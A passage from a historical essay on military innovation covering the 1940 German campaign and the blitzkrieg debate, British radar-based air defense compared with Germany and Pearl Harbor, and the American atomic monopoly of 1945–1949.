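The Germans' fast decisions also depended on some dishonesty by field commanders, who took more freedom than Hitler meant to give them. On the night of the crossing, General Ewald von Kleist, Guderian's superior, reported that all three divisions were over the river but not how few men had crossed, because he didn't want Berlin to interfere. Erwin Rommel, who led another panzer division farther north, switched off his radios so that nobody could call him back. He then drove through a sleeping French division near Avesnes in the dark. On May 17 General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that Hitler was terribly nervous and frightened by his own success.

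German tanks reached the Channel coast on May 20 and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium, though hundreds of thousands of men escaped by sea. In six weeks the Germans lost more than 800 tanks, about a third of their starting number.

### Was there a blitzkrieg doctrine?

The victory astonished the Germans. Their leadership had prepared for battles lasting years, as in the First World War, according to the publisher's summary of the 2022 edition of Frieser's *Blitzkrieg-Legende*. The word "blitzkrieg" had appeared occasionally in the 1930s, usually meaning just a short war. The foreign press popularized it, and German propaganda then adopted it. Doughty quotes the historian Michael Geyer, who called blitzkrieg as an operational design "a make-believe spectacle" put together in hindsight.

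The German army was much less mechanized than the legend of blitzkrieg suggests. In March 1939 it had 590,250 horses, about one for every six soldiers, according to a German report cited in Panzerworld's *Horses in the German Army*. An ordinary infantry division had around 5,300 horses, according to Lone Sentry, and its men walked. Ten panzer divisions carried out the fast attacks that made the 1940 campaign famous.

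The plan was partly luck too. The staff began to study an Ardennes attack in earnest only after January 10, 1940, when a German aircraft came down in Belgium and the French obtained parts of the existing plan. Frieser regards the result as a gamble by a country that had blundered into a war it expected to lose, and HistoryNet's reviewer thinks a merely decent Allied performance should have stopped it. Doughty, however, thinks a single day's delay at Sedan could have been disastrous for the Germans, but that they would probably still have won, with much heavier losses. If the Belgians at Bodange had held for longer, the attack might have failed despite Germany's better organization.

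How much of the blitzkrieg model is right depends on what "doctrine" means. Germany had no theory that tanks and aircraft would win whole wars in weeks, and its leaders did not foresee what happened. This weakens the claim that a few visionaries understood a new technology when everyone else failed to. But Germany did have shared, practiced ideas about combining arms, attacking on a narrow front and letting the officer on the spot decide, some of them much older than the tank. Newland describes the campaign as a traditional German war of movement to which the army had added engines, armor and air power, and finds no revolutionary doctrine in it.

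Revisionist historians mostly strengthen this second claim. Frieser credits the German victory to superior command, and Doughty credits it to better doctrine, leadership and training, along with luck and French weakness. HistoryNet's reviewer questioned the argument that blitzkrieg never existed, saying that a campaign of daring, surprise and top speed sounded rather like blitzkrieg to him.

### Attackers need a cooperative defender

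In *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (2022), the political scientist Stephen Biddle offers a version of the organizational argument that does not depend on a blitzkrieg doctrine. He explains results by force employment, meaning the tactics and operational methods each side uses. In his book *Military Power*, he argues that the same technological change can have opposite effects depending on how forces use it.

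Since about 1917, he argues, firepower has been so deadly that attackers rarely break through a defense that is deep, well supplied, under cover at the front and backed by reserves. They can advance against it only slowly and with heavy losses. Quick breakthroughs happen when the defense lacks one of these elements. In 1940 the French had a thin line on the Meuse and their best mobile troops in Belgium. At Kursk in 1943 and in Operation Goodwood in Normandy in 1944, concentrated tank forces met deep, prepared defenses and advanced slowly, with heavy losses. The attackers had tanks in all three cases, so tanks alone cannot explain the different results.

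This explanation attributes Germany's victory in 1940 partly to French actions rather than to German skill alone. It also explains why a good method can stop working even when the army using it still knows how to carry it out.

Biddle's argument does not seem circular for most of his conditions, because an observer can count the lines of trenches and the reserve divisions before the battle starts instead of calling a defense shallow only after it breaks. Motivation, which he also includes, is harder to measure in advance. When he wrote in November 2022, Ukraine had retaken more than 6,000 square kilometers around Kharkiv in under two weeks against thin Russian defenses but had made slow progress against deeper ones in Kherson. The next summer Ukraine attacked deep Russian defenses and failed to break through. SIWPS's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs* reports that he blamed the depth of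 the defense, and his earlier article would have led a reader to expect the failure.

The French reserves in 1940 fit Biddle's theory awkwardly, because they existed and many reached the right area. An army that decides too slowly may be unable to use its reserves in the battle. The theory can account for this only if having a reserve includes being able to use it in time.

### How rivals caught up, and why the method failed in 1941

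Other armies could openly see what had happened in France. The US Army created an Armored Force in July 1940, and the Soviet Union started rebuilding the large tank formations it had been breaking up. Making the new units work took much longer. The Red Army was still reorganizing when Germany attacked in June 1941, and by Biddle's figures it lost over 100 divisions in a season. It encircled a German army at Stalingrad in November 1942 and stopped a massed German tank offensive at Kursk the following July. In the summer of 1944, American forces broke out of Normandy in Operation Cobra, and the Allies retook most of France in about a month. Germany's lead had therefore lasted two or three years, which is a long time in a war, and the Soviet Union lost millions of men while it was learning.

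During that time the method won Germany enormous battles but not the war. The trouble started in the summer of 1940, when Britain, protected by the Channel, refused to make peace. This puzzled Hitler. By the end of July he had decided to attack the Soviet Union, partly to take away Britain's last hope.

Hitler's generals planned the invasion of the Soviet Union as if the victory over France had been a fair test of their army. They had studied their own mistakes after invading Poland, but Doughty's essay in Matthews recounts that after France they showed little interest in doing so and came to believe their own propaganda. In July 1940 Halder and the army's commander agreed that 80 to 100 German divisions could easily beat the 50 to 75 good ones they thought the Soviet Union had. The planners expected a war of 9 to 17 weeks, so they gathered no large stockpiles, and German factories kept making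 a remarkable quantity of civilian goods. Halder counted on trucks to haul supplies twice as far as his logisticians thought they could.

In France, the panzer divisions had to cover about 250 kilometers from Sedan to the sea, and Paris was close by. Moscow was about 1,000 kilometers from the border, and most of the German army still moved on foot. German planners foresaw that Soviet troops might retreat into the interior, so they planned to destroy them near the border. They destroyed a great many, but the Soviet government, unlike the French, had enough territory to lose whole armies and keep raising new ones.

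On July 3, twelve days into the invasion, Halder wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to say Germany had won the campaign in two weeks. But the Red Army counterattacked outside Moscow in December.

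## Radar in Britain, Germany and Hawaii

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and detecting their echoes. By the early 1930s engineers in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan were all working on it. According to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the Pentagon's net assessment office, German and American prototypes in 1939 were better than almost all the British sets. Yet only Britain had an air defense system that could act on what its radar showed. The comparison is cleaner than the one between French and German tanks, because three organizations used much the same device to warn of air attacks.

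### From Daventry to the coastal chain

In the Royal Air Force's 1934 exercises, the defending fighters intercepted only half of the daylight raids, according to *Radar Contact!* (DeGering, 2018), or two in five attacking planes, according to *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026). Bombers had become so fast that by the time people on the coast saw or heard them, fighters on the ground no longer had time to climb to meet them. That November a government committee estimated that the fighters needed sixteen minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour, which meant detecting it about seventy miles out.

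In January 1935 a committee of outside scientists met for the first time under Henry Tizard, a chemist who had flown in the First World War. It asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a radio "death ray" could disable aircraft. He and his assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not. But Wilkins remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aircraft disturbing their signals, and the two men proposed using radio to find bombers instead.

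In February Watson-Watt's team set up a receiver near the BBC's short-wave station at Daventry while a bomber flew up and down the transmitter's beam. They detected the bomber out to about eight miles. Hugh Dowding, who ran the air force's research, then released £12,300. By July the team could track aircraft 34 miles away, and in December the Treasury paid for the first five stations of a coastal network called Chain Home.

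Watson-Watt followed what he called "the cult of the imperfect", delivering something good enough as soon as possible. The stations had fixed steel towers 350 feet high and used long wavelengths that were already out of date. But by September 1939 about twenty of them, which had cost about £10 million, could reliably detect aircraft sixty or seventy miles away, close to the distance the 1934 estimate required.

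### Practicing interceptions without radar

Tizard saw early that a warning would be useless unless someone on the ground could direct a fighter to a moving bomber. In August 1936, when Watson-Watt's research station had a single transmitter tower, trials began at Biggin Hill, a fighter base southeast of London. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says the trials used a radar station from the start. But Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* cites an April 1937 meeting where participants noted that no radar had yet been available.

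At first the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height, so the controllers could work out where they were. If the fighter flies at the same angle as the bomber to the line between them, their paths form an isosceles triangle and meet at its tip. Both aircraft have the same distance to fly, so a fighter that is at least as fast as the bomber gets there in time. Pilots called this angle the "Tizzy angle", after Tizard.

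The fighters succeeded in 26 of the 28 straight runs. Then the bombers began to change course, and controllers had to recalculate while the fighters were in the air. During one run the station commander, Wing Commander Eustace Grenfell, saw that someone had miscalculated. He judged a correction by eye and called it out, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that an experienced controller could do much of the work by instinct. By April 1937 the fighters had come within three miles of the bomber in 17 of 20 trials, even though it was changing height, speed and course.

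The difference between these figures and the 40 or 50 percent of 1934 is only a rough measure of the gain from the new method. The early bombers were flying an agreed course, and a fighter three miles away in cloud might still see nothing. But the trials showed that ground control could work if the information was good, and they gave the air force a tested procedure before it had more than one working radar station.

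### How an echo became an interception

By the summer of 1940 the process worked as follows.

1. A Chain Home station sent out short pulses of radio waves, and an operator watched a cathode-ray tube for echoes. The delay before an echo showed how far away the aircraft were. The operator also estimated their direction, height and number, and the station telephoned the results to Fighter Command, the headquarters for Britain's air defense.

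2. Several stations often reported the same aircraft in slightly different places. Staff in the filter room, at Bentley Priory in north London, compared the reports, threw out the likely errors and produced a single track for each raid.

3. They passed the track to operations rooms at Fighter Command, at the headquarters of its four regional groups, and in the sectors into which each group was divided. Plotters there moved markers across a large map.

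4. Chain Home looked only out to sea. Once the raiders had crossed the coast, the volunteers of the Observer Corps followed them by eye and ear.

5. The group headquarters decided which squadrons to send up and which to keep back.

6. A sector controller spoke to the flight leader by radio, gave him a course and height, and corrected them as the raid moved, until the pilots could see the enemy. A radio signal from British fighters helped the controllers avoid mistaking them for Germans.

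Information could go from a radar station through Fighter Command to the sectors in as little as four minutes. A bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covers almost seventeen miles in that time, so each extra delay on the telephone used up a good part of the warning time.

During the 1939 summer exercises, teams of scientists helped find the delays by watching people work in the filter and operations rooms. They noticed that plotters often lost a raid as it passed from one section to another, and recommended having one officer do nothing but track it. This was early operational research, the use of scientific methods to study how forces operate as well as what equipment they carry. The historian Stephen Budiansky, cited by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, traces the field's beginning to Biggin Hill.

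### Did radar win the Battle of Britain?

From July to October 1940, the German air force, the Luftwaffe, tried to win control of the air over southern England so that Germany could invade. DeGering counts about 600 modern British fighters against nearly 1,000 German fighters and more than 1,400 German bombers. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar*, a review of a history of radar, holds that the Allies would have lost without it. By contrast, *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II*, a US Air Force staff college paper, calls radar's pivotal role a myth and Chain Home a technical dead end, but says the British integrated Chain Home skillfully into their command system.

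Cortes estimates that Germany lost almost 2,000 aircraft and Britain about 1,500, which does not suggest an overwhelming technical advantage. The system mainly helped by letting Dowding, by now head of Fighter Command, send small numbers of fighters where they were needed and keep the rest on the ground, which he could not have done with standing patrols. The Germans also mistook the small formations they met for a sign that he had few fighters left. Adolf Galland, a German fighter ace, said that British fighters were guided to their positions from takeoff, and "we had nothing of the kind."

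Dowding also needed enough fighters to guide. Parliament had begun paying for a larger air force in July 1934, seven months before the Daventry experiment. Campbell writes that in the year after the Munich agreement of September 1938, British expansion began to outpace the Luftwaffe's, especially in fighters and radar. By late August 1940, the shortage of pilots may have been more pressing than the shortage of aircraft. Fighter Command had lost a quarter of its pilots, and their replacements had less than two weeks' experience with a squadron.

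The Germans also made two serious mistakes. They bombed the radar stations in August but soon stopped, because quick repairs and mobile spare sets convinced them the attacks were failing. They then bombed the fighter bases with more success, until Hitler and the Luftwaffe's commander, Hermann Göring, embarrassed by British raids on Berlin, turned the bombers on London on September 7. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thinks the RAF might have lost if the Germans had kept attacking its bases. London was also at the limit of the German fighter escorts' range, and the controllers now had a single target to defend.

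Radar did not decide the Battle of Britain on its own, but it is hard to see how the British could have managed without it. Events the following winter support this, since good organization could not make up for missing equipment. When the Germans switched to night bombing, Fighter Command still had its filter room, operations rooms and trained controllers, but Chain Home could not bring a pilot close enough to see a bomber in the dark. One night in November, about 100 British aircraft went up against a raid on Birmingham, and the only German loss was an accident. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties for each German aircraft it shot down. The number fell to 47 once the British had radar sets small enough for fighters, inland stations that could follow individual aircraft, and new methods for using both.

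### Better sets in Germany

The German navy paid for the research that produced Freya, an early-warning radar with a range of about 100 kilometers. The electronics company Telefunken developed Würzburg, which measured an aircraft's height as well as its distance and direction. Würzburg was the best radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns until 1942 or 1943. Both radars used much shorter wavelengths than Chain Home, so they needed smaller antennas and could distinguish targets that were closer together.

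The German navy kept its air-warning radar secret from the Luftwaffe. Göring was furious when he found out at a demonstration in July 1938, but the navy told him the Luftwaffe could invent its own. The Luftwaffe ordered some sets anyway, but treated them mainly as a way to need fewer ground observers. It connected the sets to the observers' existing telephone network, which was too slow and had too few lines.

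On the second day of the war, German radar detected British bombers approaching the port of Wilhelmshaven, but the fighters were only taking off as the bombers turned for home. On December 18 the defenders reacted in time, and only 10 of 24 British bombers got back. Local defense could work well against a small daylight raid, but it worked poorly against larger raids at night because each air district defended its own targets and had no filter room to sort out the reports. When observers heard engines overhead, a controller would send up more fighters, even though the engines often belonged to German fighters already there. The fighters shot at one another in the dark while German guns fired at them all. The Luftwaffe did not put its warning system, guns and fighters under one headquarters until February 1944.

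One defense of the Germans is that in 1939 they did not want a system like Britain's. They expected to attack, and put their effort into radio for coordinating fast offensives. Gilli and Gilli raised the same objection against Horowitz, that failing to adopt something shows incapacity only if one was trying to adopt it. This defense explains the lack of a system in 1940 fairly well, but it is much less convincing after March 1942, when heavy British bombing began. Germany then had good reason to want a national system, yet took almost two more years to create one.

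By then the Germans had also lost their technical lead. In January 1939 they had officially given up work on very short wavelengths because they lacked staff and a powerful enough transmitter, and the Allies made their great advance in that area. German failures later in the war are therefore poor evidence of the effect of organization alone. The years 1939 and 1940 are a better test because German equipment was still ahead.

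The Luftwaffe also failed to discover what the British had built, although anyone could see the towers. In May 1939 it sent the airship Graf Zeppelin along the English coast with radio receivers, but the crew heard only static. Chain Home tracked the airship the whole way, and when its navigator radioed his position to Germany, the British could tell that it was wrong by nine miles.

### The warning from Opana

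On the morning of December 7, 1941, two American privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar set at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu in Hawaii. At 7:02 they saw an unusually large echo. It came from the Japanese aircraft that would start bombing Pearl Harbor at 7:55.

The army had ordered its radar stations to operate only from four to seven in the morning. At seven the plotters at the information center, the Hawaiian equivalent of a filter and operations room, left for breakfast. When Opana telephoned at about 7:20, the only officer there was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot who had done one earlier shift. He told the operator, "Well, don't worry about it." Tyler later told the Roberts Commission (*Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*) that he had suspected American B-17 bombers were on their way from the mainland, and a flight of them was in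 fact due.

Tyler had about 35 minutes of warning, more than twice what British planners had asked for in 1934, but he could not have done much with it. He had no controller, no way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, no fighters standing ready and, by his own account, very little idea of his duties. A correct guess might have got some guns manned and some planes into the air, but it would not have led to anything like a British interception.

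Major Kenneth Bergquist was the officer trying to build a proper system. In March and April 1941 he had attended an air defense school in New York that taught methods based on British experience. The report he wrote on his return disappeared. He then put together a small control center in a basement at Wheeler Field, and headquarters asked what right he had to do it. According to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist*, the Signal Corps insisted on setting up the radar stations itself before handing them over to the airmen, which he thought delayed the work by about a month. He also needed liaison officers from the navy, the bomber force and army headquarters, but one general kept telling him that they "couldn't be spared."

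Bergquist had a reason to blame others, since he had posted Tyler to the center and admitted that he could not recall telling him to call if anything came up. The generators also broke down, and the army had not finished checking the radar for blind spots. But what happened after the attack supports his view that lack of cooperation was the main obstacle. He told the board that he could then get whatever he asked for immediately. He had his people within a day or two, and the center was running around the clock in about a week.

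### How Britain did it in five years

The week in Hawaii is a misleading measure of how fast an organization can change, because Bergquist could copy a working design and the Signal Corps had already trained the plotters and radar operators fairly well. The British had to invent the design, and they took about five and a half years to get from the Daventry experiment to the Battle of Britain. That was slow compared with the three weeks from Trinity to Hiroshima, but much faster than the British army's progress with tanks.

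Britain had experience of organized air defense before it had radar. By the end of the First World War, London had a central control room where plotters wearing headphones marked raiders on a large map, with new reports every half-minute. Major General E. B. Ashmore, who had commanded London's air defenses, oversaw the founding of the Observer Corps in 1925. Alexander argues in *‘Despised and Neglected’?* that Britain developed its air defenses continuously from 1922 to 1940, and the air power historian David Jordan also credits the victory to work throughout the interwar years. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* says instead that the effort faded after a treaty eased fears of France in 1925 and revived only when Hitler began to rearm. Either way, the air force already had people who understood telephones, maps and control rooms,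 and it took five years to fit radar into a familiar kind of organization.

Fear of German bombing made officers willing for the first time to take advice from civilians on tactics. Dowding insisted that servicemen and scientists work side by side, so that each group learned what the other could and couldn't do. They still quarreled. Dowding complained that the Air Ministry was arranging trials behind his back. Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, pressed so hard for infrared detectors and aerial mines that other members of Tizard's committee resigned, and the ministry re-formed the committee without him.

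The British army faced the same enemy in the same years and did much worse with radar for its anti-aircraft guns. The historian Louis Brown, quoted by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, writes that the War Office wanted scientists "to do what they were told" and did not want them working closely with serving officers. The army put much effort into the radar sets, but nobody worked out how to get their readings to the guns, so crews had to improvise connections during the first month of the Battle of Britain. The physicist Patrick Blackett, a member of Tizard's committee, then led a group that found a way to turn the readings into a track the gunners could use. In the autumn of 1940 the guns fired more than 6,000 shells for each aircraft they destroyed. By the spring of 1942, with better radar and better methods, they needed 1,830.

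## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

For 49 months, from the Trinity test to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949, the United States was the only country that could make an atomic bomb. In September 1945, the Army Air Forces told Groves that they wanted at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. He had enough fissile material for one or two, and the country took more than three years to build 123. This slow buildup does not fit the nuclear model, under which the monopoly should have been an enormous advantage from the first day.

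### Counting the bombs

Hardly anyone knew how many bombs there were. When General Curtis LeMay, who ran research for the Army Air Forces, asked Groves in April 1947, Groves replied that he forced himself to forget the numbers. Even Senator Brien McMahon, who had largely written the 1946 law that put the bomb under civilian control, had to ask in a 1949 speech, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

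The government released the early stockpile figures only in 1993, according to Norris's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The official count, from the Department of Energy (1993), is much lower than the count in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by NRDC, an environmental group where Norris used to work. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, published in a scholarly reference work, also gives the higher numbers.

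| Year | Official count | NRDC, end of year | Explosive power of the official stockpile (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The two sets of numbers can be easily reconciled, because each NRDC figure is the average of two successive official ones, rounded up where necessary. For example, 50 and 170 give 110. Whoever calculated the NRDC figures apparently treated the official ones as midyear counts and averaged them to estimate year-end totals. That is mostly reasonable, because the historian David Rosenberg had already dated the totals of 13 and 50 to the middle of 1947 and 1948. But the official figure of 2 for 1945 must be a later count, since no bomb existed in the middle of that year.

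The choice of series matters most for 1948. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin that June, the United States had about 50 bombs, less than half the higher series' figure for that year.

### Parts, teams and aircraft

The United States could not have used even 50 bombs quickly, because it stored them in pieces. Early in 1947 it probably had parts for seven bombs and had assembled none. A year later, 39 people needed two days to put one together. The armed forces had no assembly team of their own in 1947. They began training the first in February 1948, and the training took six months. When tension over Berlin rose that March, the only existing team was in the Pacific preparing for tests. Delivering the first assembled bomb to the 509th, still the only atomic bomber group, would have taken about five days, and planners doubted that anyone could assemble twenty in a month. The first mass-produced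 bomb, which was quicker to assemble, went into production in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin.

Aircraft that could carry the bomb were also scarce. The 509th had 15 modified B-29s in August 1945. Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that absorbed the group in 1946, had 23 at the end of its first year and 35 about fifteen months later. Modifying a plane cost only $32,500, but the mechanics needed security clearances that could take six months. By March 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the bomb, had approved 124 clearances and had more than 3,200 pending. Secrecy also kept the maker of the new B-45 bomber from learning the bomb's size, and the first B-45s could not carry it.

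In January 1948 Strategic Air Command had six trained atomic crews. Serious reform of the command began only that autumn. By early 1949 it had more than 120 bombers modified to carry atomic bombs, still too few for its war plan.

In 1945 a small unit could deliver the bomb because a huge wartime air force supplied nearly everything it needed. Demobilization then shrank that air force from more than two million people to about 300,000 by May 1947, and the number of combat-ready groups fell from 218 to two by December 1946. At Bikini Atoll in July 1946, after months of practice, a crew from the 509th missed the battleship it was aiming at by nearly half a mile, and the ship stayed afloat.

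### What an atomic attack would have achieved

American planners expected a war to begin with a Soviet invasion that would overrun most of continental Europe. Their plan for early 1949, Trojan, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities in response, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. The first 25 bombs would have fallen on the ninth day.

During the Berlin crisis James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, what such an attack would do. They gave the question to six officers from the army, navy and air force under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, an airman. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949) assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, an accuracy the Bikini crew had just about managed.

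With those generous assumptions, the attack would temporarily reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It could kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and still won. The committee concluded that the bombing "would not, per se, bring about capitulation", and that it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. The bombing would not seriously impair the Red Army's ability to advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although the advance would weaken later, mainly because the army would run short of fuel.

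Harmon and his colleagues considered the bomb extremely valuable but insufficient to win a war alone. They called it the only means of quickly inflicting serious damage on Soviet war industry, and wanted the United States to be able to deliver as many bombs as possible. They expected early use to save many Allied lives, provided that other forces exploited the shock.

The report's reliability is uncertain. Its estimate of Soviet morale rested on interviews and reading about the Soviet people, and the Joint Chiefs told Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, to treat it as informed opinion. Nobody had told the intelligence officers who forecast the Soviet advance how many atomic bombs would fall or when, so their forecast did not account for the bombing. A Joint Staff paper of December 1948 had predicted that Soviet industrial output would fall by more than half. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the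 air force chief, protested strongly against the committee's conclusions, while the navy, which was competing with the air force for money, was delighted with them. But Harmon was an air force general, so the report is hard to dismiss as navy advocacy.

A second group studied whether the bombers would reach their targets, a question Harmon's committee had been told to leave out. In January 1950 it estimated that 70 to 85 percent of the bombers would reach and hit them, but that 30 to 50 percent of the force might be lost. It also admitted that it knew little about Soviet air defenses.

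### Eastern Europe and Berlin

The monopoly did not keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Communists loyal to Moscow took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and then of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but his counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket and conceded little.

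This was a hard test for any weapon, since the Red Army already occupied most of these countries. To make Stalin withdraw, the United States would have had to threaten a new war against a recent ally, over territory it had never held. Berlin was a better test because the Soviet Union was trying to change the situation there, while the Western powers were trying to stay.

On June 24, 1948, Soviet forces cut the remaining rail and barge traffic to West Berlin. RAF100 Schools' *Britain and the Berlin Airlift 1948-49* quotes British military advisers who called the Western position "militarily unsound". They pointed out that the Russians could force the garrisons out without firing a shot, so the West would have to start any fighting. The bomb gave so little leverage in large part because a threat of atomic war over coal and railway traffic was not very believable when the Soviets only had to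 wait.

President Truman chose to supply Berlin by air. He also sent B-29s to Europe, but refused the air force's request for custody of atomic bombs, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Two squadrons reached England on July 17, 1948, and two more groups followed within weeks. Carl Spaatz, who had just retired as air force chief, wrote in Newsweek about the immense power of a group of B-29s armed with atomic bombs, but none of the planes in England could carry one. LeMay, who then commanded American air forces in Europe, later said they "weren't too much good". The first unit that could carry atomic bombs arrived in July 1949, two months after the crisis ended.

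If the deployment was meant to make Stalin lift the blockade, it failed. He maintained the blockade for another ten months and gave in once it was plain that the airlift could continue indefinitely. At its height, 300 British and American cargo planes brought in more than 5,600 tons of supplies a day, although the Joint Chiefs had predicted in July that an airlift could not work for long.

The airlift may have depended on the bomb, however. Slow, unarmed transports flew some 275,000 flights through corridors that Soviet fighters and guns could have closed. Stalin kept the pressure below the level of war, and elsewhere he had also avoided directly challenging the United States outside the area his army controlled. One explanation is that he feared a war in which only his enemy had atomic weapons. Another is that he feared any war with the United States, because his country was in ruins and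 American industry was largely intact. Both were true, so we cannot tell from Berlin how much the bomb added to his caution.

Historians disagree about how much the monopoly helped the United States. Gregg Herken stressed how little it achieved in diplomacy and how much it encouraged Americans to rely on an advantage they would soon lose. Marc Trachtenberg gave it more weight, arguing that the Western governments could risk founding a West German state, which Moscow bitterly opposed, partly because the United States would probably win a long war. David Holloway, who worked from Soviet sources, argued that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened.

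Holloway's view seems the most persuasive because it explains both Molotov's stubbornness and why Soviet forces didn't shoot down the Berlin airlift's transports. It also suggests why Americans overestimated their leverage, since a threat that can prevent an attack may still be useless for extracting a concession.

The monopoly did more for America's friends. After the war, Britain and France had wanted no atomic bombers on their soil. By 1948, Britain was accepting American bomber groups before the two governments had agreed on terms for using the bases. In spring 1949, ten European states joined the United States and Canada in NATO. Truman could promise to defend Europe while keeping the military budget small. He was promising more than the bombers could then deliver, but few people outside the government knew it.

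### Why the United States did not strike first

Because the American monopoly would not last, some people were tempted to use it while they could. Early in 1946, Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside a firm alliance possess atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them. Others suggested an ultimatum backed by the threat of war.

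The military case for this was poor. As late as 1948 the air force would have needed weeks to deliver a few dozen bombs, and General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command, thought he needed at least 200 delivered at once. The Red Army could meanwhile have taken Western Europe, which the United States wanted to protect. American intelligence often could not find the targets for a limited strike on Soviet atomic plants.

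Officials also found preventive war repugnant. Truman's advisers considered a surprise attack in NSC 68, the strategy review they completed in April 1950, and rejected it. They doubted that atomic bombing would make Moscow surrender, and thought that many Americans would regard an unprovoked war as morally wrong. Later that year, Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

Bad forecasts removed the urgency, since an official who believed in 1949 that the Soviet bomb was four years away had no need to decide anything that year. Talk of preventive war increased after the Soviet test, when the American stockpile was becoming large enough to make an attack more plausible but the risk of retaliation was also emerging.

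### Why the monopoly ended in 1949

Stalin ordered a full-scale program in August 1945. The Soviet Union then had to make enough fissile material, the task that had taken up most of the Manhattan Project's budget. The United States and Britain tried to prevent this by buying up the world's rich uranium ore. American-controlled ore could be 50 percent uranium, while Soviet mines often had to work with 1 or 2 percent, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Poor ore made the work more expensive, but a government that did not care about cost could dig up more of it. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium in quantity started in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb 14 months later.

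Spies shortened the work. The best known was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed on details of the implosion design. The device exploded in August 1949 had a yield of about 22 kilotons and may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb, according to Lobner. Soviet designers had a better idea of their own, which they tested in 1951, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the program, wanted something that he knew would work. Right after the explosion he telephoned a man who had seen the Bikini tests and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" (Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* tells the story.)

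Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records of the first Soviet atomic test for the National Security Archive, relies on Holloway's work for the estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. It could not have saved much more, because they still had to produce the plutonium themselves. Without espionage, the test would probably have come between summer 1950 and summer 1951, and the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years.

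### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and James Conant wrote that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. Their estimate was almost exactly right, counting from Stalin's order to build a bomb. Groves expected the Soviets to take about twenty years, largely because he thought little of their industry and believed the West could control the uranium supply.

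The CIA's forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate over time. In October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that one could appear before 1953. In July 1948 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated these dates five days before the first Soviet test, and again on September 20, 1949, three weeks after it, while other parts of the government were analyzing the fallout.

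The analysts had good evidence against their view. From late 1946, an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal. According to Steury, shipping documents showed that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year. The analysts calculated that this much uranium would feed two large reactors, but they decided that the reactors could not be real because prewar geological surveys showed too little ore in the Soviet Union.

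The British forecast of January 1951 was closer, even though the British made the same assumption about uranium. That date falls within the range that seems likely without espionage, so espionage may explain most of the British error, but it cannot explain the CIA's choice of 1953.

CIA director Hillenkoetter told Congress in October 1949 that the agency's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb had been wrong by only "a few months". He was measuring from the earliest date in the estimate, mid-1950. Senator McMahon read out the most probable date, and a colleague called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

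### Finding the test, and doubting it

The United States was much better at detecting the first Soviet atomic test than at predicting it. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then army chief of staff, gave the Army Air Forces the job of detecting foreign atomic tests. By the spring of 1949 weather planes were routinely flying over the North Pacific with filters to catch radioactive dust.

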